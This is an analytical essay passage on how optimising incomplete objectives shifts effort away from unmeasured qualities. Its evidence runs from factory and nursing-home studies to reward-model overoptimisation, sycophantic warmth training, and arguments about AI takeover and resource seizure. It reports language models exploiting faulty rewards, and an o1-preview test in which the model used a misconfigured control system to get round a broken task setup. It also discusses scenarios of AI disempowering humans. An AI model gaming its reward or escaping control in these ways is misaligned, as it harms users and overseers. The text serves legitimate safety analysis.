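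The encouraging letter produced something like a reallocation phase. In the regression, it raised output with no detectable rise in the defect rate, so workers seem to have had some room to speed up without becoming careless. The bonus, a stronger incentive, raised output more but also raised the defect rate. However, the raw defect rate did rise in the letter round, and half of the workers had already been through the bonus round by then. The comparison is also between two strengths of incentive, not between earlier and later stages of one. Hong and colleagues had hourly records that could in principle show the order in which output and defects changed, but they didn't report how defects developed over the course of a round. They used the records to show that the gain in output lasted all day, and that a 1 per cent rise in a worker's hourly output went with a rise of about 1.9 per cent in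 the defect rate.

The results also depended on how the factory normally paid its workers.

| Normal pay | Rise in output with letter | Rise in output with bonus | Effect of bonus on defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | 21.1% | 50.1% | 97.0% increase |
| Payment per item | 1.2% (not significant) | 4.9% | No significant change |

The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also finds a significant loss of quality only among workers on hourly wages.

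The hourly workers gave up quality, which at first seems to conflict with the two-phase claim. Hong and colleagues speculate that workers paid per item were already producing nearly as much as they could. If so, those workers should have had only quality left to give up, while hourly workers should have been able to use their slack to speed up. However, in the researchers' model, each further increase in speed becomes harder at a growing rate, so the same bonus changes a fast worker's behaviour less. The workers paid per item may also have sacrificed quality long before the experiment, when they were first paid that way. The experiment can't settle this, because the two groups worked in different factories on different tasks.

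### Nursing homes with published scores

In 2002 the US government began publishing scores for nursing homes on some aspects of care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published aspects improved and the unpublished ones deteriorated. She found no evidence that homes reduced the inputs that affect quality, so they seem to have taken effort from the unpublished aspects and put it into the published ones.

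The programme started in six states in April and reached the rest in November, which let Lu compare changes in the pilot states with changes elsewhere. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* uses data on 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September of that year. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Most of these aspects had no counterpart in the published scores.

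The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems, a published measure, fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6. The share confined to bed also fell. Scores for depression and for two kinds of help that residents needed didn't clearly change. Inspectors issued 1.2 more citations per visit than they otherwise would have, with the increase in areas such as quality of life and administration. Citations for unpublished aspects of medical and personal care hardly changed, perhaps because some work that improves a published score also improves related care, which would offset the effort that homes moved elsewhere.

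Lu warns against concluding that the residents were worse off overall. Moving effort towards the published aspects could be a good use of limited staff if those aspects matter most to residents' health. She calls this shift "teaching-to-the-test" but uses the phrase neutrally.

The 1,035 nonprofit homes in the sample started with fewer citations but responded much as the commercial ones did, so a charitable purpose didn't protect what the government left out of the scores. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished aspects.

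In the study, monthly citations followed parallel paths in the pilot states and elsewhere until April, then rose in the pilot states and fell in the others. A long period of harmless improvement therefore can't have come first, though one of a few weeks could have occurred without showing in the averages. The main comparison uses different homes before and after the policy began, so it can't follow any single home through two stages.

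Some of the improvement in nursing-home scores may also be false, because homes supply part of the data themselves. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of nursing-home ratings and self-reporting, found little evidence that homes failed to improve because they hired too few staff or ineffective ones. It suggests false reporting as a strong possibility but offers no direct evidence. False reporting would game the measure without necessarily taking care away from residents. In *The Quality Measures Domain in Nursing Home Compare*, Konetzka, Davila and colleagues examined homes that scored well on self-reported data but badly in inspections. They concluded that the good scores were mostly meaningful, though these homes still had deficiencies. False reporting could explain some of the gains in published scores, but not the extra citations in Lu's data, since inspectors issued those.

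More recently, Chen and Dillender found in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that around an inspection, nursing homes bring in more and better staff, admit fewer people and temporarily discharge more residents. Nearly all these changes disappear as soon as the inspection ends.

This study observes timing, but the sequence it finds isn't reallocation followed by extraction. The inspection measures care only while inspectors are present. The later drop in staffing doesn't by itself show extraction, which would require care outside the inspection to fall below what it would have been if nobody inspected the home. The extra staff suggest that homes can provide better care than they usually choose to pay for. The temporary discharges look more like gaming if their purpose is to leave staff with fewer residents to look after during the inspection. The ratings still predict which homes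 are better.

### Where unrewarded results held up

Hong and colleagues reviewed the wider research and found relatively weak evidence that people sacrifice quality for quantity. They think one reason is that in most earlier studies the employer could see the unrewarded results, and the workers knew it. In Lazear (2000), for example, a company paid workers for each car windscreen they installed but made them replace any faulty installation at their own cost. Hossain and List (2012) ran an experiment in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found that a bonus for quantity did no detectable harm to quality.

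Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) studied academic referees, whose job includes both visible and hidden work. When a journal paid referees to submit their reports on time, they became much faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, didn't change, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. This may be a small case of extraction, limited to the work that referees did anonymously.

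Workers who expect to lose their jobs over bad work are therefore effectively maximising an objective that includes quality, even if the pay formula omits it. The two-phase claim applies to the objective people actually pursue, so a study in which managers can see quality is a poor test of it.

Experiments on teachers' pay in Kenya, by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), and in India, by Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2013), are more encouraging. According to Hong and colleagues, pay for performance improved the results it rewarded without harming the unrewarded results that the researchers measured. This is consistent with reallocation, but the teachers might also have worked longer, or coached pupils in ways that raised marks more than knowledge. The experiments also don't establish whether a stronger or longer-lasting incentive would have harmed the unrewarded results. Fryer and Holden (2012)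 studied payments to pupils themselves and found harm to unrewarded results among low achievers but not among high achievers.

Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) found that performance pay had no noticeable effect on either rewarded or unrewarded care in US health plans. This result shows neither reallocation nor extraction, so it has no bearing on which comes first. It also isn't evidence that unrewarded care is safe, because if the payments didn't change the care they rewarded, doctors had no reason to take time from anything else. Lu cites the same study for the point that effort depends on the benefit of improving a measure relative to the resources required, and uses this to explain why some published nursing-home scores didn't move. For example, even excellent nursing may not make a resident independent if she can no longer walk.

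In a few studies, the unrewarded results improved. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues (2012) found that workers paid per item produced better work than workers on a fixed wage. In an experiment by Hossain and Li (2014), workers responded to a generous rate per item by improving quality, although their pay didn't depend on quality. They seem to have been returning a favour, which is neither reallocation nor extraction. Hong and colleagues point out that some studies in this literature used temporary or irregular workers, who may not behave like permanent staff.

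## Evidence from AI systems

Researchers can pause an AI system's training at any point and test it on anything they like, which nobody could do with the nursing homes. AI experiments could therefore establish the order of the two phases more easily than studies of organisations can. But most AI experiments compare only the start of training with the end, or combine everything people value into a single number.

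It is also often unclear whether any resource is scarce. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI and proves that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. But the proof assumes that resources are finite. That is clearly true of the hours in a school week, but it is hard to say which resource is limited for a chatbot.

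### Scores from reward models

Developers often improve a language model with a reward model, a second program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise a language model too strongly for that score. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) supplied the reference score in place of people. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

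They then raised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* stand for how far the answers have moved from the language model's original ones (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The change in the reference score is then close to

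*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

where α governs the early gain and β the later loss. With best-of-*n*, the peak comes at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gains came before the losses, and Gao and colleagues remark that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's curves look very similar to their own. But Gao's team attributes the losses mainly to the proxy's mistakes about unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra words had stopped helping.

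Some of their other results fit this explanation better than they fit extraction. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the language model, so the fall there can't come from the model losing one ability as it gains another. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so a larger model didn't postpone the fall either. Larger proxies and more comparisons did help. Extraction could still happen within each answer, if a sentence of flattery takes the place of a sentence of fact, but a single reference score isn't enough to detect that.

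*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning still fitted well when GPT-4's verdicts were used as the reference. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, so long answers are at most part of the problem.

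Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest reference score that each proxy could reach. The gain grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), a term that rises by only about 40 per cent over that range. (A plain logarithm fitted almost as well.)

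In Aouad and colleagues' theory, each answer has its own independent quality, so choosing a better answer doesn't use anything up. The gain is limited because the comparisons give only limited information about which answers are good. In the music school, the point at which pupils start to lose depends on how much time is left for music. With a reward model, the corresponding point depends on how much the proxy has learned about people's preferences, and Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers with more data can safely optimise further.

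*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, is unusual in reporting several early stages of a single training run. The run had 476 steps, and the researchers tested accuracy on 84 questions held out from training.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Score for looking like a lawyer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.937 |

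Accuracy was already falling between the first two of these checkpoints, though it may have risen briefly during the first 15 steps. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and corrected only four of the original's errors.

The trained model's answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer, so lack of space can't explain their lower accuracy. The reward seems to have favoured answers that looked expert. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that avoided a firm conclusion. Either way, the model seems to have exploited a faulty measure.

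### Insulin, road space and places in a feed

Diversion is easier to recognise where the system handles something countable. Laidlaw and colleagues trained programs on proxies in five settings, including the traffic, pandemic and tomato examples described earlier. Where they could, they also trained programs on the true reward to find out how much room for improvement there was. The figures below show each program's true reward, as the median of five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ from row to row.

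| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The glucose program, which gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, comes closest to extraction. The true reward reflects the patients' health, but the proxy prioritises spending less on insulin, so the program saves money by giving patients less of the insulin they need. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one such program that tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, yet over time its patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

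The chatbot setting, like Gao and colleagues' experiment, used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the reference, so the proxy's errors are again the likely cause. Both causes apply to the tomato robot. A false reading gives it an incentive to stand in the sprinkler, and this takes time away from watering plants.

These figures don't show whether gains came first. Gains were possible, because training on the true reward beat the base policy in all four settings where the researchers tried it. They also trained programs on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the base policy. With the best kind and strength of penalty, the true reward ended above the base policy's in every setting, and it reached −47.6 in the glucose setting. So some changes that raised the proxy also helped patients. Those changes may have been harmless reallocation or modest extraction from something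 in good supply, and the total doesn't show which.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 users in February 2023. The algorithm favoured tweets that it predicted a user would engage with, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about every tweet, in random order, without saying which list it came from.

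Here the scarce resource is space at the top of the user's feed. Every tweet that the algorithm moves into the first ten pushes another one out. The tweets it chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

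Twitter's timeline resembles the recommendation system that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagined, which also started from something like a chronological list. Twitter's algorithm gave places to tweets that raised engagement, and the political tweets it chose matched what users said they wanted somewhat less well. It also relied on a faulty measure, since an angry reply counts as engagement even if the reader would rather not have seen the tweet. The audit compared the two lists at one point in time, long after users had started using the algorithm's help to choose whom to follow, so it doesn't show whether an earlier version of the algorithm had served them better.

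Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets by how much each user said they wanted to see them. The new top ten had less anger and less partisanship than the algorithm's choices. But most of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side hardly changed. Stated preferences are therefore also an incomplete objective for anyone who values exposure to opposing views.

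### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the facts. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model factual and medical questions. No resource as definite as insulin or places in a feed ran short in these experiments.

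The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, or 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is much higher than these averages. When a user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

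Answer length explains very little of the difference, although comforting words might have crowded out facts. The rewriting instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), asked for replies not much longer than the originals. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and the researchers still found a rise of 7.0 points after allowing for length.

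Limited model capacity doesn't explain it well either. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also raised error rates in some cases, though less consistently than training did. Instructions don't change a model's parameters, so warmth can't have displaced knowledge in those cases.

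Warmth and accuracy may instead compete within the answer. If a sad user says the earth is flat, a reply can't fully agree and also correct the mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human writing often contains this conflict, and that models learn it from there. As a control, they trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on rewritten replies doesn't by itself explain the warm models' extra errors.

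This is a trade-off between warmth, which the training was meant to increase, and accuracy, which it was meant to preserve. The two do not draw on a shared resource. The models also learned by imitating examples, so they had no warmth score to exploit. The researchers saved versions of each model throughout training but compared accuracy only between the original and the version after two passes through the data. By then warmth had stopped rising quickly and the errors had already appeared, so there could have been a brief earlier period when warmth rose without reducing accuracy.

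Better training examples might avoid some of the side effects. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakness on their own test of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. If changing the examples can reduce the harm without making the replies colder, ordinary warmth training stops short of the frontier, and part of the loss was not necessary for warmth.

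### Training on several rewards

Some 2026 experiments varied what the reward included, which comes closer to testing directly what happens when something is left out. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on problems in several languages. When the reward had no term for language, the model kept to the requested language only 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent under a procedure that rewarded it for doing so.

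If the model solves problems more easily in English, switching to English raises its score. But the user then doesn't get an answer in the language they asked for, which the score doesn't measure. The head teacher makes the same trade when she takes time from music. The comparison is evidence that including an attribute in the objective matters, but it doesn't show when the model switched or whether it had first used up other ways to improve.

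Including language in the reward created another difficulty. At first the researchers added a reward for language to the reward for solving the problem, and the model received the language reward even when its answers were wrong. Wrong answers accounted for between 44 and 82 per cent of all reward. Their language was nearly perfect, so the measure of language was accurate. The fault was in adding the two rewards, because the model could get a good deal of reward from language alone, which was easier than solving the problem.

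Adding a reward can also damage something that none of the rewards covers. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. An extra reward for keeping to a set length didn't improve the translations and lowered the model's score on a Chinese reading test by about two points. Reading comprehension and translation share parameters, so model capacity could be the scarce resource. But a two-point drop in one comparison is weak evidence, and the extra reward may simply have disturbed the model.

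When training improves one quality and harms another, the one that improves isn't always the one given extra weight. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into formal diagrams. Its rewards covered several kinds of quality, including syntactic quality (following the rules of the notation) and pragmatic quality (being easy to understand), and three of the rewards each gave extra weight to one kind. With the larger model, all three weighted rewards improved pragmatic quality and harmed syntactic quality, even the one that emphasised syntax. That looks like movement along a frontier between the two qualities, but in the same direction whichever quality was emphasised.

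With the smaller model, an alternative reward function did better than all three weighted ones on every kind of quality. The weighted rewards had therefore left the model short of the frontier, so every quality could still have improved at once. An optimiser that stops short of the frontier may harm one quality without improving any other, so a fall in an unrewarded or underweighted quality isn't enough to prove extraction.

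Agents that can act on other computers have more ways to raise a score. If an agent broke into an outside system to learn how its evaluation's scorer worked, this would partly fit the mechanism, because the harm would fall on something the score didn't count. But it would be closer to exploiting the measure than to taking resources from an unmeasured variable, and the agent might try it long before it ran out of legitimate ways to improve.

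## What greater optimising power changes

The head of the music school has 100 units of teaching time, and the worst she can do is abolish music. A much more powerful optimiser could control far more resources, find uses for things that nobody now treats as resources, and get round the laws and contracts that protect what its objective omits. Some AI researchers argue that a system with this much power and an incomplete objective would cause a catastrophe. Their argument has four premises:

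1. The system's objective omits some things that people value.
2. Those things use resources that the system could convert into whatever its objective counts.
3. Greater power brings those resources within the system's reach and lowers the level to which it can push the omitted things.
4. People discover the problem too late to correct the objective or stop the system.

If all four are true, the omitted things end up near their lowest physically possible level. This is a catastrophe only if people can't do without them, as with the essential variable in the logarithmic example.

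The idea that a small omission can destroy nearly all value comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* summarises it as the claim that optimising the world for a slightly modified version of an accurate description of human values would produce a result that is undesirable by the original description. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a mind that has every human value except boredom, and so repeats a single excellent experience forever.

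The premise about resources draws on the argument that more energy and matter help with almost any task, so a system may collect them even if its objective doesn't mention them. In the school example, this means that λ, the extra score from one more unit of budget, is above zero for most objectives.

In part I of *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes how machine learning could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" by making people better at getting what they can measure. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, spells out the steps. In this scenario, people give AI systems easily measured proxies to pursue in policing, legislation and business, and let them make more and more of the decisions. Eventually the proxies diverge from what people really want, but by then people can't take back control.

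Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that evidence for one step of such an argument doesn't support the others. If each of the four premises is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is only about 41 per cent. The paper also distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future but may still live in comfort. Christiano's part I leads to something like disempowerment. An argument for extinction must also show that the system would take what people need to stay alive.

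### Why early success is weak evidence

Suppose two schools each waste four hours a week. One head teacher's formula counts reading, mathematics, music and play, while the other's counts only reading and mathematics. Both head teachers put the wasted hours to use, and the pupils at both schools benefit. Someone who knows only that the pupils are better off can't tell which school has the complete formula. Checking whether music and play gained any of the recovered hours would be more informative.

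Greater power makes early success more misleading. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* represents optimising power by a number *k*. When *k* is zero, the system has no effect. As *k* rises, the outcomes that score highest become more likely, until the system almost always achieves something close to its best possible score. In one version, the system multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by

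*e*^(*k* × the outcome's score)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The railway junction described earlier shows the effect. The system's scores there are right, except that a crash scores highest. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of one in a million and the other settings split the remaining probability equally.

| Optimising power *k* | Average true value | Probability of a crash |
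|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 6% |
| 150 | 0.08 | 91% |
| 200 | 0.00 | 99.9% |

Engineers who tested the system at 10 and again at 50 would see it improve and would probably never see a crash. Extraction is different from a crash, but a system that extracts can pass its early tests in the same way.

A weak system may do no harm through extraction only because it can't reach the unmeasured things. For example, a head who has no authority over the music teachers behaves just like one who values music. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished, makes a similar point about people who seem to have no great ambitions. Nobody has ever offered them the universe, so their behaviour so far is poor evidence of what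 they would do with it.

Early success is better evidence that an objective is complete if the optimiser could have taken resources from unmeasured things from the start. A head teacher who begins with the transfer that most advances her objective would take time from music at once if the objective left music out. So if she has full control of the timetable and still leaves music alone, her objective probably includes it in some way.

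### Whether the objective really omits anything

Developers train a modern chatbot on human writing and on people's judgements of its answers, instead of writing its objective as a short formula like the ministry's. Its objective may therefore give at least a little weight to most things people care about. The first premise could then be false if "omits" means a weight of exactly zero.

*Niceness is unnatural* gives a reason to doubt this by arguing that human kindness depends on many accidental details of how people's minds work. A very different mind would probably differ in those details, and people might not recognise the result as kindness. An AI system could therefore give weight to something close to what people value and none to the thing itself.

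Testing a proxy can't guarantee that it is safe to optimise. With 20 railway switches instead of two, there are more than a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can still lead to a crash. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves a stronger result for worlds that vary continuously. However closely a test requires the proxy to match human values, and however rarely it allows exceptions, some proxy that passes will lead to the worst possible outcome. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst state. The paper calls this proxy unnatural and predicts that most natural proxies that pass a strict test will be good.

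### Whether a powerful system would want the resources

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Plants and animals contain far less energy than the Sun, but he points out that such an AI can use both. It gains from using living things as fuel whenever they contain more energy than it takes to collect them.

The Sun is a more valuable target. According to *On Eating the Sun*, it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and the theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the computer's energy, most of which is in its mass. A system whose objective always rewards more computing could therefore use almost any matter.

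Some things people value, such as friendship, use hardly any energy or matter. But friends need food, air and warmth to live, so an optimiser that takes these destroys the friendship too. It is therefore enough for the second premise to hold for the conditions that keep people alive, even if it doesn't hold for every omitted value.

The pursuit of ever more resources requires an objective that more resources can always improve, unlike a formula that caps the credit for each tested subject. Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that whether an AI pursues resources depends on the system and the limits on it, and they reject the inference that every capable AI must seek power.

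Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to rely on an AI that stops early. A company that built one would find it less profitable and replace it. An AI that only wanted a good enough result might still build a successor without that restraint, because that would also be good enough. And if training produces an objective with a hundred parts, the AI would gain from more energy even if only one part had no limit. Similarly, if the ministry capped reading but not mathematics, the head would still gain from cutting music. The last reason assumes that training tends to produce at least one unlimited part, which nobody has established.

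His evidence is a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The model had to break into a computer program and retrieve a hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that a configuration error had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. This shows that training a system to solve hard problems can lead it to find routes its developers didn't plan for, which supports the premise that a more powerful optimiser can make use of more of its surroundings. It is much weaker evidence that an optimiser would seek resources without limit, because the task had a definite end.

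An optimiser may also preserve things its objective omits because they are useful, as the factory owner preserved some of his workers' health. Greater power tends to weaken this protection. Soares argues that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow, and that horse numbers fell sharply once there were cars. An AI that could build better workers than people would have no practical reason to keep people healthy.

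### Whether Earth would keep its sunlight

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that the Solar System's size is no reason to expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to leave Earth alone, although it is a common reason for optimism. He imagines superintelligences surrounding the Sun with energy collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would mean giving up that share of their energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but being rich doesn't give him a reason to do it.

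If the AI gives no weight to anything on Earth, the size of the Solar System doesn't protect people, because the AI would still take Earth's resources for a very small gain. Yudkowsky adds that if the AI does care about people, it doesn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

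Trade would not necessarily let people keep their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes the more productive country 26 hours of work and the other 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they exchange the surplus, they need 25 and 45 hours. But this assumes both countries keep their land and workers. If the stronger country could produce more on the other's land than it would get by trading, it would gain more by taking the land.

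In a discussion below Soares's post, Christiano mainly replies that an AI may well give people some weight, and that very little would be enough for it to spare them. He guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main drawback of sparing people would be having to develop more slowly to keep Earth habitable, a delay he thinks would be closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of human societies' resources is about $100 a year, and they spend far more than that on things such as protecting the environment and honouring gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano therefore expects even slight preferences for or against human survival to matter more than the resources. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

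Soares answered that his post was only about complete indifference. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to replace humans with a version it likes better.

Yudkowsky and Christiano are therefore mostly answering different questions. Yudkowsky is right that Earth isn't safe just because sparing it would use few of an AI's resources, and Christiano doesn't dispute this. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people as they are, and neither has direct evidence about superintelligences.

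One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong noted that Arnault gives millions to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for others would be right. Another thought Arnault would be more willing to let people keep something they already had than to grant a stranger's request. A third argued that an AI might care a little about people but not enough. It might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival, but if it is already taking Earth apart, that person needs an artificial habitat, which costs far more. Others doubted that humans would be the only candidates for an AI's generosity, since earlier AI systems or other species might have as good a claim.

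### Small weights and growth

In the music school, the protection a small weight gives depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the head controls 100 units. Her formula gives each of the two measured variables a weight of 1, and it now gives the third variable, which started with 60 units, a weight of 0.1 instead of zero.

| Value of *x* units | Units the third variable gets | Budget needed to give it 60 units again |
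|---|---|---|
| Square root of *x* | 0.5 | About 12,060 (121 times as large) |
| Logarithm of *x* | 4.8 | 1,260 (12.6 times as large) |
| *x* | 0 | No budget is large enough |

With square roots, the third variable's share of the budget is *w*²/(2 + *w*²), where *w* is its weight. With logarithms, it is *w*/(2 + *w*). Neither share depends on the size of the budget, so the third variable grows in proportion to the budget. If the budget doubled every year, the variable would regain its 60 units after about seven years with square roots and after less than four with logarithms. If its weight is zero, it gets nothing, however large the budget.

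The weight needed to protect Earth's sunlight also depends heavily on how value grows with resources. To secure 4.5 ten-billionths of the budget, the third variable would need a weight of about 1 in 33,000 if value grows with the square root of resources, but only about 1 in a billion if it grows with the logarithm. If value is proportional to resources, the third variable would need as much weight as each of the measured variables. Christiano's figures are for the share of resources an AI spends on people. A slight preference leads to spending of that size only if the AI's other goals have diminishing returns, or if the AI sets aside part of its budget for each goal.

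A share may also be too small to be useful. If the third variable is food and people need at least 5 units to survive, half a unit saves nobody. With square roots, the budget would have to grow about tenfold before that share reached 5 units. A school that abolished music can hire new music teachers when its budget grows, but growth doesn't bring back people who have starved. A patient optimiser that put some weight on their survival might feed them until the budget grew, whereas one that cared only about the present might not.

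Even a complete recovery can leave people with little influence. With a budget of 12,060 units, the third variable is back to its original 60, but its share of the budget has fallen from 60 per cent to about half a per cent. Clarke thinks Christiano had a similar outcome in mind, in which people are better off than today but their values are only one of many forces shaping the future.

### Owners who can resist or bargain

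So far, nobody has defended the unmeasured variables. Suppose instead that the music department owns its 60 units and sells each one for at least what it is worth to the pupils, with the price deducted from the head's score. At the measured frontier, another unit would add more to her score than it is worth to the pupils, so both sides can gain from a sale. They stop trading at equal thirds, which is the best outcome for the pupils, because the price makes up for the head's formula still omitting music.

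This works only if taking the time by force would lower her score at least as much as trading for it. Suppose she loses a fixed amount of score for each unit she takes without permission, because she has to argue with the school's governors. If the penalty is 0.10, she takes no units this way. If it is 0.08, she trades for some time, takes more without permission, and leaves music with about 22 units. Below about 0.07, she takes everything. An optimiser that becomes more powerful may therefore trade fairly for years and then stop when the penalty for using force becomes small enough.

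Clarke uses the colonisation of New Zealand to illustrate how owners can lose control even when they bargain. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. They sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in wars with those that had them. Each tribe therefore had a strong reason to sell, but every sale let in more settlers, which weakened all the tribes. In 1848, the British bought more than 30 per cent of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought those who resisted.

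The tribes' bargaining was also incomplete, because the price each tribe accepted could reflect its own loss but not the harm to the others. The case suggests that owners need to bargain together and have a way to enforce the agreement after the buyer has grown stronger. But it is only one case, and the British were competing for the land itself, whereas an AI might need very little of what people use.

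The ability to resist can also make people a target. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, and that killing them might be easier than guarding against this. Carl Shulman replied that even several AI guards for every person would take far less than a trillionth of a superintelligence's resources. Christiano is more worried about conflict between AI systems. Developing a few days faster hardly changes the total resources available, but it could give one side a much larger share. A system at war might therefore refuse to slow down for people, even though a system at peace would.

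### Whether correction comes too late

One critic of Christiano's story argued that people usually notice when a new method gives bad answers. George Dantzig, for example, who invented the simplex method for solving optimisation problems, used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. The critic thought that people had treated computers in a similar way, trying them on many problems and continuing to use them for the ones they solved well. The critic added that if the danger were real, some of the harm should already be visible.

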